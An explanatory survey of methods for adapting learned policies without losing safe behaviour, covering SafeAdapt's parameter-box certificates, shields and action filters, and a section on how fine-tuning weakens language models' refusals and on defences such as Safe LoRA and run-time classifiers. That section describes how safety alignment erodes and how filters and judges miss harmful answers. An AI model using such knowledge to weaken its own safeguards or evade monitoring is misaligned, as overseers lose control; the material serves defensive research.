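SafeAdapt can sharpen the probabilities before adding them up, so that fewer safe policies fail. It does this by dividing the network's scores by a temperature below 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the first example, the total safe probability rises from 0.60 to about 0.76, which passes even the stricter threshold. Sharpening doesn't change how the actions rank by probability, so it cannot make an unsafe greedy choice look safe.

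### What the theorem guarantees

To certify a box, SafeAdapt takes the lowest score of each safe action and the highest score of each unsafe one within the box, and calculates the total probability of the safe actions from these. In the tiny network with weights that vary by 0.1, the worst-case scores are 1.71 for the safe action and 1.21 for the unsafe one. The safe action then has a probability of about 0.62, which is above the threshold of 1/2 for a single safe action.

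If the worst-case total exceeds the threshold in every safety-critical state, every policy in the box makes a safe greedy choice in each of these states. Clipping keeps the parameters in the box, so the guarantee holds after each update. It is deterministic, holds for any distribution of starting states, and is available before adaptation starts.

The proof requires finitely many states and actions, a source policy that passes the threshold, and greedy action selection. It also assumes that every safety-critical state has at least one safe action. Because of this assumption, checking single steps can protect an entire run. A safe action always leads to a safe state, which also has a safe action, so the agent never has to enter a dangerous state.

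The theorem does not guarantee that the box contains a good policy for either task. The source policy might be the only useful one in it, and learning the downstream task might require leaving the box.

### Results in two grid worlds

The team compared SafeAdapt with EWC and unconstrained retraining on Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple, the apple-collecting task described earlier. For each task, all the methods used the same training algorithm and network, which had two hidden layers of 64 units for Frozen Lake and 256 for Poisoned Apple. The table shows averages over ten repetitions. "Safe states" is the share of the source task's safety-critical states where the greedy action is safe, and "safe runs" is the share of source-task runs without an unsafe move.

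| Environment | Policy | Safe states | Safe runs | Source reward | Downstream reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Source policy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| | Unconstrained | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | Source policy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| | Unconstrained | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
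| | EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

On Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt kept every source-task run safe and lost no performance on the downstream task. Unconstrained retraining scored 0.88 in every repetition, which fits all ten policies having one wrong choice among eight critical cells. EWC's average and spread fit five policies with no wrong choice and five with one. Six of its ten policies completed a safe run, so one of those five probably had its wrong choice in a cell it never reached.

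The evidence for SafeAdapt is weaker on Poisoned Apple. All the adapted policies completed their source-task runs safely, so the certificate didn't prevent any accidents in these tests. It did preserve safe choices in states off the usual route, which would matter if the agent started elsewhere.

SafeAdapt protects safety on the old task but not skill. On Poisoned Apple, its reward on that task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unconstrained retraining. On the old lake, one of the ten adapted policies never fell into a hole but no longer reached the goal. The lake results make the method look better at preserving skill than it is, because avoiding holes is a large part of reaching the goal.

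Neither environment tests a real conflict between tasks, in which the same input requires opposite moves. Frozen Lake includes a marker for the current layout. Poisoned Apple doesn't, and Anisimov and colleagues consider it harder for that reason, but its input lists the position of every safe and poisoned apple, so the network can still tell the layouts apart. In a real conflict, the box would enforce the old task's safe move, even if that move was fatal in the new task.

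### Larger lakes

Another test used the same small network on lakes of three sizes with a different arrangement of holes. At all three sizes, SafeAdapt's policies were safe in every critical state of the old lake, while no policy from unconstrained retraining completed a safe run there.

| Size | SafeAdapt, source reward | SafeAdapt, downstream reward | EWC, safe states | EWC, safe runs | Unconstrained, safe states |
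|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 6 × 6 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

With EWC, the share of safe states rose with the size of the lake, but fewer runs were safe on the larger lakes than on the smallest, probably because a longer route passes more dangerous cells.

SafeAdapt's downstream reward fell slightly on the largest lake, which may mean that the box left too little room for adaptation. The drop is hard to interpret because the paper reports ten repetitions and an average reward of 0.88, which ten rewards of 0 or 1 cannot produce. Seven successes in eight repetitions would match the reported average and spread, but the paper does not explain what happened to the other two. The largest lake also has only 64 cells, so the test provides little evidence about robots or vehicles.

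### What the certificate leaves out

The theorem covers only the source task. On the new lake, the agent learns by trying moves at random, and it can fall into holes at any point during training, which lasts up to 50,000 steps. The paper does not count these falls. A downstream reward of 1.00 shows only that the finished policies reached the goal without falling in tests. Engineers who cannot accept accidents during training need another safeguard.

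The guarantee also requires greedy action selection, especially with sharpening. Suppose a state has one safe move with probability 0.28 and three unsafe moves with probability 0.24 each. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.05 raises the safe move's probability to about 0.88, above the 0.75 threshold. A greedy agent is safe in this state, but an agent that samples from the original probabilities picks an unsafe move 72 percent of the time. The guarantee therefore does not cover an agent that returns to the old task and keeps exploring there.

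The certificate also depends on the labels being correct and up to date. If the labelling rule misses the hole to the left of x, the search treats left as a safe move and can certify a policy that takes it. When the old lake becomes slippery or its holes move, the labels and the box no longer describe it.

The labels cover only the next step, so they are not enough for systems with momentum. The assumption that a safe action always exists fails for the sled two cells from a hole at speed three, and for an agent at x on slippery ice. SafeAdapt can certify such systems only if the labels also mark the earlier moves that make danger unavoidable. Finding those moves requires a shield's backward search, which needs a model. Anisimov and colleagues suggest, as future work, taking the labels from a shield.

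The requirement to list every critical state rules out most physical machines, whose positions and speeds vary continuously. Dividing each variable into steps soon produces too many states, as it did for the drone with twelve variables. Interval arithmetic could in principle process a range of states along with the range of weights, since every layer after the first already receives ranges as input. However, this would loosen the bounds and shrink the certified box.

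Large networks have the same problem even with a short list of states. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the early layers of deep networks to become almost frozen, because small changes there widen the ranges in all later layers. More precise bounding methods such as CROWN could certify larger boxes but take longer to run. Anisimov and colleagues leave it to future work to determine how the size of the box depends on the network's design.

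## Do the same distinctions hold when a language model is fine-tuned?

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, its actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), and it gives every possible next token a probability. Before release, developers usually train the model to refuse harmful requests, which they call safety alignment. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller data set for a particular use, such as summarising conversations. Here, refusing harmful requests is the source task and summarising is the downstream task. Each fine-tuning update makes the example answers more probable, and the usual objective has no term for refusals.

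### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then sent the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers. After one pass through the data, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2. Mixing safety examples into Alpaca only partly prevented the rise for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose share was 21.8 percent with 250 examples and 22.1 percent with 1,000.

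Newer measurements are less uniform. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four newer models on five harmless data sets and tested them with 1,840 harmful questions. Safety generally fell during the first two passes through the data and then improved. Training on school maths problems raised Llama-8B's share of harmful answers from 5.1 to 6.9 percent but lowered Qwen-4B's from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Results also depended on the benchmark, with the maths-trained Llama-8B safer than the original on one and less safe on another.

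Medical fine-tuning also has mixed effects on safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that it made one family of models safer and three others less safe. The loss of safety can be large. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 33 to 38 percent of harmful requests on three benchmarks after ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions.

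Safety can also change while the parameters stay the same. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode off and on. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four model sizes, for example from 31.7 to 40.8 percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. A safety test therefore covers only the way the model was run during the test, much as SafeAdapt's certificate covers only greedy deployment.

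### Projecting the weight update

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, restrict the parameters. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small correction ΔW. Safe LoRA needs two versions of the model, one with safety alignment and one without, and no safety examples. For each layer, it calculates the change that alignment made,

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned,

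and the matrix that projects onto the directions of this change,

C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

If ΔW and its projection CΔW point in sufficiently different directions, the program replaces ΔW with CΔW.

Suppose alignment changed a layer only along the first of two directions. An update of (3, 4) projects to (3, 0), and their cosine similarity is 0.6. If the threshold is 0.35, the program keeps the original update because 0.6 is above it. An update of (1, 4) has a similarity of 0.24 to its projection, so the program replaces it with (1, 0) and discards most of what the layer learned.

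Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 86.7 percent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca with LoRA, and 6.7 percent after fine-tuning with Safe LoRA. Its average harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.25 with LoRA and 1.09 with Safe LoRA. The failure rate probably exaggerates the danger, because it counts any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a failure.

Hsu and colleagues assume that V captures safety, and they prove no limit on harmful answers. The projection C also has no effect on updates if V is square and alignment changed the layer in every direction, because C is then the identity matrix. Safe LoRA's faster formula, VVᵀ divided by the size of V, avoids this by giving more weight to the directions that alignment changed most, but it is not a true projection.

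Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested Safe LoRA independently. They chose the LoRA version with the highest accuracy and two Safe LoRA versions, one for accuracy and one for safety. Each cell below gives accuracy on the new task, then the share of harmful answers, both in percent.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, maths | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
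| Llama-8B, science | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Qwen-4B, maths | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 78.1 / 6.6 |
| Qwen-8B, science | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

Safe LoRA helped on both maths tasks, though the safest version of Llama-8B lost almost all the accuracy it had gained. On the science task with Qwen-8B, both Safe LoRA versions were less accurate and less safe than ordinary LoRA.

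Researchers also disagree about whether safety occupies a separate set of directions. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared weight changes from safety training with those from harmful training. The two never overlapped most strongly with each other, which they should have done if both acted on a shared safety component. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that safety training with LoRA acts in directions almost separate from the model's main ones, with a similarity typically below 0.1. Training all the parameters gave similarities generally above 0.4. The two papers compare different things, but the second suggests that the separation depends on the safety training method.

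Successors to Safe LoRA change what the projection removes or what defines it. *CSULoRA* (2026) weakens the parts of an update outside the estimated safety directions instead of discarding them. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) permits only updates that barely change a layer's outputs on a sample of harmful prompts. If X contains the layer's inputs for these prompts and ΔW · X = 0, the update does not change the layer's outputs for those inputs. This guarantee does not cover other prompts, and it weakens if earlier layers change the inputs or if the method also permits directions with a small effect.

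None of these methods bounds the model's behaviour over a whole region of parameters, as a locally invariant domain does.

### Limiting changes to the first tokens

Other researchers restrict the token probabilities. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that alignment mostly affects how an answer begins. The unaligned Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of test requests. When the team made each answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share fell to 2.1 percent. A model can therefore seem safe after learning little more than how to start a refusal, and fine-tuning can remove that behavior by changing a few token probabilities.

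Their method multiplies the usual training gradient for each token by

w = 2 / (1 + rᵝ),

where r is the token's policy ratio, with the aligned model as the base policy. The setting β is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. At the start of fine-tuning, r is 1 and w is 1 everywhere. Once a token has become ten times as probable, w is about 0.02 with β = 2 and 0.89 with β = 0.1. Training then almost stops changing the early token but continues to change the later one.

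After ordinary fine-tuning on conversation summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 23.4 percent. With the constraint, it rose only to 3.2 percent, and the summary score was 50.1 instead of 51.7. The constraint lowered performance more on maths, where accuracy was 37.4 percent instead of 41.7. Google's Gemma-1.1-7B lost almost no safety under ordinary fine-tuning on these tasks, so there was little loss for the constraint to prevent.

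The method needs only the aligned model as prior knowledge, but it gives no safety guarantee. The factor w never reaches zero, so r has no upper limit. The method also calculates r only on the fine-tuning examples, so its effect on harmful requests depends on how the network generalises. With a hard limit on r, SPoRt's policy-ratio bound would apply, but even a limit of 1.01 per token would let the bound grow about twentyfold over a 300-token answer.

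Safety examples can also be used before fine-tuning begins, to make refusals depend less on the first tokens of an answer. The 2024 paper trains on answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal, and the resulting model lost less safety in later harmless fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains the model in stages and measures how strongly this suppresses unsafe tokens. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 of an answer was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard training.

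Engineers who have safety examples can also limit how much safety declines during fine-tuning, but *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a limit on the average decline can hide failures. Suppose the correct refusal becomes ten times less likely for 4 of 100 prompts, which raises the loss by 2.3 on each. If the loss falls by 0.1 on each of the other 96, the average loss still falls slightly. The paper therefore limits the share of prompts on which the model gets worse, much as Canary limits the share of costly runs.

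*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) studies reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, such as solutions to maths problems. It derives an upper limit on the loss of safety when training keeps the KL divergence from the old model small. The loss disappears if reward and safety are statistically independent. Independence is hard to confirm for a new task, and it fails if the reward favours answers that a safe model would refuse.

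### Filtering at run time

A run-time filter does not change the fine-tuned model. It uses a trained classifier to block harmful prompts or answers. It resembles a shield, but it relies on a classifier, which can make mistakes, instead of a model of the environment. In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested three moderation tools on 100 harmful answers. The tools flagged 17, 21 and 27 percent of them, while GPT-4 gave all 100 the worst rating.

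A filter that works well on one model may also work less well after that model is fine-tuned. *HyperSafe* (2026) argues that general classifiers can miss failures specific to one fine-tuned model. Its method generates a small classifier for each model from measurements of how fine-tuning changed the network's internal activity. The system refuses prompts that the classifier flags as harmful and lets the fine-tuned model answer the rest. The method needs no safety data at deployment, but someone must first train the system that generates the classifiers. The evidence for it comes from benchmark tests, and it gives no formal guarantee.

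*C-SafeGen* (2026) does offer a guarantee, an upper bound on the safety risk that holds with high probability under stated assumptions. While the model writes, a guardrail model checks the text and the program adjusts how it samples the next tokens. A separate calculation gives the bound, which can be no more reliable than the judgement of what counts as unsafe.

### Why there is no complete list of forbidden tokens

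SafeAdapt needs every safety-critical state and the unsafe actions in each to be identified. The first obstacle for text is the number of states. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ answers of 100 tokens. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this growth as one reason nobody can calculate the exact probability of a harmful answer.

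For the frozen lake, a short rule, "a move into an adjacent hole is unsafe", can generate the labels. No such rule exists for text. If one did, size alone would not rule out a certificate. The word "mix" is harmless in a cake recipe but may be dangerous in instructions for making a poison, and a harmful explanation may contain no single token that makes it harmful. Text is easier than the sled in one respect, because a model that only writes can usually stop or refuse at the next token. One-step labels might therefore be enough if people could define exactly when a text becomes unsafe.

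Automatic judges don't supply that definition. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that some models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, classified many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. A second judge, which checked whether the model had complied, sometimes showed the opposite trend on the same model. Latif and colleagues add that a model may give harmful help in its visible reasoning and then refuse in its final answer, so the verdict also depends on which part is judged.

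SafeAdapt's certificate would be impractical even with perfect labels. In a state with M safe tokens, it requires their total probability to exceed M/(1 + M). With 50,000 safe tokens, that threshold is about 0.99998, and one would have to use interval bounds to prove that a network with billions of parameters meets it.

### What a statistical certificate can cover

Engineers can instead certify the probability of a harmful answer to one prompt, using repeated samples and a fixed judge. As with robot runs, 300 safe answers support an upper bound of about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. But the lower bound is zero, so these samples can't show how unsafe a model is if harmful answers are rare. The 2026 work on sound bounds gets a higher lower bound by steering the model towards harmful answers and correcting for the steering.

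Such bounds can be too wide to be informative. *Lumos* (2025) certified bounds on the probability of a safe answer to individual prompts. For one ordinary prompt, the bounds for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were 0.08 and 1.00.

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, certify the update instead. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update should affect, such as medical questions. After training, engineers run the old and new models on other inputs and measure how often their decisions differ, a rate called the leakage. The test only compares the two models, so nobody has to label which decisions are correct or safe.

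If 451 such inputs show no change, the engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that leakage is at most 2 percent. A test with a fixed number of samples would need about 149. The 451-sample method needs more because it adapts to an unknown leakage rate and covers every tolerance at once. A sequential test designed for one tolerance chosen in advance needs 172. With either sequential method, engineers can check the result after every sample and stop once it is good enough.

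Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B on medicine changed 22.1 percent of its decisions on medical questions, but it also leaked into other subjects, changing 9.9 percent of decisions there. Running the old model again with different batches changed only 0.7 percent. Accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the leakage. Usama and Qadir added a penalty for departing from the old model's decisions on unlabelled prompts, which cut the leakage of medical and legal LoRA updates three- to sevenfold. A few hundred to a few thousand samples were then enough for a 5 percent certificate, though on one of two models the penalty removed part of a small medical gain.

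The certificate limits how much the model's behavior changes, but it doesn't measure whether those changes are dangerous. Suppose 1 percent of requests are harmful and the old model refuses them all. If the new model answers them all and changes nothing else, its leakage is 1 percent, so it could pass a test with a 2 percent limit. Engineers could run a separate test on harmful requests, with "refuse" and "comply" as the two decisions, but they would again need a reliable judge and a representative sample. Repeated updates also weaken the guarantee because their leakage limits add up.

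Usama and Qadir obtained their certificates mainly on multiple-choice questions. In open-ended chat, they certified no updates, and different batches changed the substance of 11 to 21 percent of answers even when the model was unchanged.

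## What changes with the place where a constraint is enforced?

Suppose an agent has learned the old frozen lake and then adapted to a new one, where the ice to the left of x is solid and the best route from x goes left. Nothing constrained the adaptation, so the agent now moves left at x with probability 0.70, down with 0.25, up with 0.03 and right with 0.02. On the old lake, moving left or right from x ends in a hole. If the agent returns there and samples its moves, it falls on 72 percent of its visits to x. If it always takes the most probable move, it falls every time. Engineers can restrict the agent's action, the next state, the action probabilities or the network's parameters, and the result at x depends on which they choose.

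### Four treatments of one policy

A filter on the action checks the requested move against a list of forbidden moves. The list for the old lake includes left at x, so the filter substitutes the most probable safe move, which is down. A requirement on the next state specifies only that the next cell must not be a hole, so a program has to predict where left leads before it can reject the move. Both methods prevent every fall on dry ice.

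A limit on action probabilities does not depend on where the holes are. If no move may be more than twice as likely as under the base policy, left and right can each have a probability of at most 0.04. The permitted distribution closest to the adapted one assigns about 0.82 to down, about 0.10 to up, and 0.04 each to left and right. The agent then falls on 8 percent of its visits to x, compared with 4 percent under the base policy.

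A limit on parameters takes effect earlier. SafeAdapt's box of allowed parameters, certified on the old lake, excludes any network that prefers left at x, but this protects only a greedy agent. The certificate's threshold for the probability of the safe moves is 0.75, so an agent that samples its actions could still fall on almost a quarter of its visits to x.

| Constraint on | When the check runs | Work involved | Falls at x with the check | Falls after removing it |
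|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Before every move | Look up one entry in a list | 0% | 72% |
| Next state | Before every move | Predict the next cell and test it | 0% | 72% |
| Action probabilities | Before every move | Solve a small optimisation problem | 8% | 72% |
| Parameters | Once before adaptation, then after each update | Bound the network's scores over the box, then clip each parameter | 0%, if greedy | 0%, if greedy and training has ended |

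SPoRt, the method that provides a proof for the policy limit in the third row, enforces that limit by projecting the action probabilities at every step while the robot is running. Training can still change the underlying network by any amount. Only the parameter box produces a network that is safe by itself.

The order of preference among the methods changes on the new lake, where left is the right move at x. An action filter that has the new map permits left immediately. The ratio limit still caps the probability of left at 4 percent, so the agent rarely takes the better route. The parameter box permits left only if the network's input shows which lake the agent is on.

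### From states to actions to parameters

These constraints are closely related. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define the safe actions in a state s as

A_safe(s) = {a : every possible next state after a lies in Ω},

where Ω is the largest set of safe states in which the agent can stay for ever. This is the winning region of a shield. The definition turns a constraint on states into a constraint on actions, and it can do so only with knowledge of which next states are possible. At x, the same requirement to avoid holes allows up and down on dry ice and nothing on slippery ice. A list of forbidden moves is therefore a state constraint that someone has already worked out for one set of dynamics.

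The parameter certificate starts from such a list and adds a second "every":

for every θ in the box and every listed state s, the most probable action of π_θ in s is in A_safe(s).

A filter enforces the same condition on one action at a time, whereas the certificate proves it in advance for infinitely many policies. (SafeAdapt's own labels use the set of states that are not unsafe in place of Ω, which makes a difference for systems with momentum.)

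Both steps can reject safe options. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a sound verification of actions may reject some safe actions but never accepts an unsafe one. Interval bounds are conservative in the same way and can reject a box in which every policy is safe. A certificate built on a conservative list of actions can therefore lose safe options at both steps.

The policy ratio is outside this chain, because its proof needs no list of safe actions and the transition probabilities cancel. It acts as a ban only when the base policy gives an action a probability of exactly zero, since any finite ratio limit then keeps that probability at zero. If the base policy includes a preemptive shield, every policy within the limit would therefore also avoid the actions the shield prohibits, for as long as the projection runs.

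### Do filters hide forgetting?

Anisimov and colleagues argue that shields and other action filters may mask the loss of safe behaviour instead of preventing it. In the example at x, the filtered agent completes every run on the old lake safely, whether the network requests a sideways move on 4 percent of its visits or on 72 percent. A test that counts falls therefore gives both networks a perfect score. The difference appears only when the filter fails, and by then the network no longer provides a backup.

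This objection is right that tests that count only accidents can miss forgetting, but engineers can detect it by also counting the filter's interventions. At x, the share of visits on which the filter has to act would rise from 4 to 72 percent. On the small lake, engineers could also switch the filter off in a simulator and check the network's preferred move in all eight safety-critical cells.

Proponents of filters argue that the network itself doesn't need to retain the constraint. Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment, so every action has a safe effect during learning. They prove that a policy that is optimal in this filtered environment, and keeps running with the same filter, achieves as much reward as the best policy that never enters a failure state. As with any shield, engineers need to recompute the filter only if the dynamics or the failure states change,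 and they can leave the network as it is. A parameter certificate is harder to replace because the existing policy may be unsafe under the new conditions, which would leave no safe starting point around which to build a box.

The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action could take the system out of Ω. The experiments in the same paper tested learned approximations of this filter on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive along a circle. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and accepted the action if the car could still come to a safe stop. It prevented every violation during training in five repetitions of both tasks, and the final reward matched or exceeded that of training without a filter. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than the methods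 without a filter.

Even when the theorem holds, a network can be unsafe without its filter, because the agent loses nothing by requesting a move that the filter replaces. Experiments can test whether networks come to depend on the filter in practice.

### What happens when engineers remove the filter

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, and tested them with the filter on and off. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) ran a similar test with a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) used a robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls.

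All three teams also lowered the reward when the filter intervened, to discourage the policy from depending on it. In the drone experiment, the penalty was the squared size of the correction multiplied by a weight. The table covers only policies trained with a filter. It gives success rates for docking and navigation, and the return out of a possible 250 for the drone.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | With filter | Without filter |
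|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | None | 92% | 34% |
| | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | None | 50% | 44% |
| | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| Drone | Weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| | Weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| | Weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Navigation | None | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| | Yes | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Dependence on the filter is a real problem, but it doesn't always occur. The pendulum agents succeeded in every test with or without the filter. In two-dimensional docking, some agents became dependent and others didn't, although only the random seed differed between them. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always carries this risk.

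In the navigation task, a policy trained with a filter and no penalty succeeded in 38.7 percent of the test environments after the filter was removed, compared with 51.4 percent for a policy from ordinary training without a filter. Ordinary training at least includes collisions that the policy can learn from.

The penalty helped in most cases, and it may account for more of the benefit than the filter did. Yang, Werner and colleagues also trained a policy with the safety reward but no filter, and it succeeded in 91.9 percent of environments. That is 0.8 points below the policy trained with both, a difference that could easily be chance with 1,000 test environments. With random disturbances added to the robot's movement, the gap grew to about four points (91.7 against 87.6 percent), so the filter may have contributed more there. Hamilton and colleagues also found that agents trained with penalties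 for violations and no filter were consistently among the best when tested without one. The filter's undisputed advantage is that it prevents accidents during training.

In the drone experiments, removing the filter at a weight of 10 left the average return at 210.7 but raised the spread from 14 to 50. Return doesn't measure safety here, because the permitted area was 5 percent smaller than the figure of eight, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break the position limits. Every type of policy in the study violated its constraints without the filter, and none did with it. Larger penalties reduced the number of violations but did not eliminate them.

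These experiments support the masking argument only in part, by showing that a system can be safe while the network inside it is not. Because the policies learned behind the filter from the start, the experiments do not show a network losing safe behaviour it once had. The evidence for that loss comes from retraining without a filter, such as in SafeAdapt's Frozen Lake experiment. A correct shield there would have made every run safe without changing the network.

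### Keep the filter or train it away?

Yang, Werner and colleagues want to do without the filter because humanoid robots have little computing power to spare and only noisy estimates of their own state. They trained a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, with a filter and a safety reward in simulation, then ran it without the filter. The robot walked around obstacles even when its commands would have led it into them, and it climbed stairs 30 cm high, which a policy trained without the safety terms could not do. However, the proof for the barrier function covers only filtered actions, so it does not apply to the robot running without the filter. In the much simpler navigation task, about 7 percent of runs still failed without the filter.

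*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) also aims to make the policy itself safer. It alternates ordinary training steps with blocks of safety steps, in which the policy learns to reproduce the filter's corrected actions. This avoids choosing a penalty weight, a choice that mattered a lot for the drone. The method works on a fixed set of demonstrations, so it provides no corrections for states missing from them.

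Other researchers plan to keep the filter permanently. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains the policy with the same filter it will have when deployed, so the policy learns tactics that rarely trigger it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also recommend keeping the filter, even after training with penalties. Training with the filter can also reduce jerky motion, because a policy trained without it may repeatedly push against a limit and be stopped, which makes the machine jerk back and forth. In tests on a real drone with the filter on, policies trained with a filter earned up to 20 percent more reward than one trained with neither a filter nor penalties.

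### Caution, scale and points of failure

A perfect action filter is the least restrictive of the four treatments. On the old lake, it blocks only nine of the 44 cell-move pairs. A ratio limit restricts all 44, including harmless ones, and the box restricts every parameter in the network. Zhao and colleagues note that methods guaranteeing safety during training are generally more conservative than those that reach safety only at the end, because they can explore fewer states. Oh and colleagues' theorem qualifies this, since a perfect filter removes only behaviour that no safe policy could use.

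Perfect filters are rarely available for large systems. According to Oh and colleagues, exact computation of the safe set doesn't scale beyond about six continuous state variables, and their car tasks had more than 40 observed variables. A filter that simulates a fallback from the current state can handle larger systems, but it needs a good simulator and a state known to be safe, such as standing still. A ratio limit works well with many state variables but poorly over long runs. SafeAdapt's certificate needs a finite list of states, so it is currently the least suitable of the four for machines with continuous states.

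Filters also add delay. In the drone simulation, the filter added about 10 milliseconds to each training step, and a controller that acts 50 times per second has only 20 milliseconds for each decision. Krasowski and colleagues say that the only feasible replacement for an unsafe action is one from a failsafe controller prepared in advance when computing the safe actions takes too long. A filter can also fail if the position estimate is wrong or the model is outdated. The parameter certificate avoids the delay and the extra component, but it also fails when the position estimate is wrong, because the network then chooses an action that is safe for the wrong cell.

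A learned filter can forget how to recognize danger. *FAITH* (2026) trains a neural-network filter alongside the policy, and as the policy becomes safer, it produces fewer dangerous examples for the filter to learn from. The method therefore keeps old recordings of unsafe and nearly unsafe situations and continues to train the filter on them. This reduces forgetting but does not rule it out, so the filter may have the same forgetting problem as a policy that enforces safety itself.

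### Combining a shield with a certificate

Shields and certificates can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. When the sled is moving at speed three, five cells from a hole, it is in danger, but SafeAdapt's one-step labels don't mark braking, keeping its speed or accelerating as unsafe, so the certificate skips this state.

Engineers could instead take the labels from a shield:

U(s,a) = 1 if P(next state is outside Ω | s, a) > 0, and 0 otherwise.

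Only braking keeps the sled in the region from which it can still stop, so the new labels mark the other two actions as unsafe. The certificate must then prove that every network in the box selects braking. Every state in Ω has at least one safe action by definition, so SafeAdapt's assumption that one exists now holds, provided that the sled starts in Ω and the list contains only states in Ω. Computing the labels requires a dynamics model of the source task, which SafeAdapt was designed to avoid. But the engineers need the model only for this step, and nothing extra has to run on the sled afterwards.

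Another combination uses the certificate to protect the old lake and a shield built from the new map to prevent falls during training on the new one. The two don't interfere, because the shield changes actions and the clipping changes parameters. However, the shield leaves the network with little training signal about where the new holes are, so the agent may depend on the shield on the new lake. Before switching the shield off, the engineers would have to train the network on the new lake's labels while keeping its parameters inside the first box, then certify a second box within the first. This is possible only if the first box contains a network that chooses safely on both lakes.

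## How much must be known before a system can adapt safely?

Suppose an agent stands on an unmapped frozen lake. Each of its four moves leads into a hole on some possible map, so no first move is certain to be safe. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, conclude that without prior safety knowledge, safety cannot be guaranteed at the first step of learning or the steps after it. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) makes the same point for systems with linear dynamics. It adds that safety can still be impossible if prior information leaves too many possibilities, and that no known earlier work had determined exactly how much prior information is needed.

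Prior knowledge therefore has to rule out some environments. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) represents this knowledge as a set of possible next states for each state and action, much like a shield's conservative model. An action is safe if every state in its set is safe. This allows the system to take a safe first step, but it may never learn enough to perform well.

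### Safety in every possible environment

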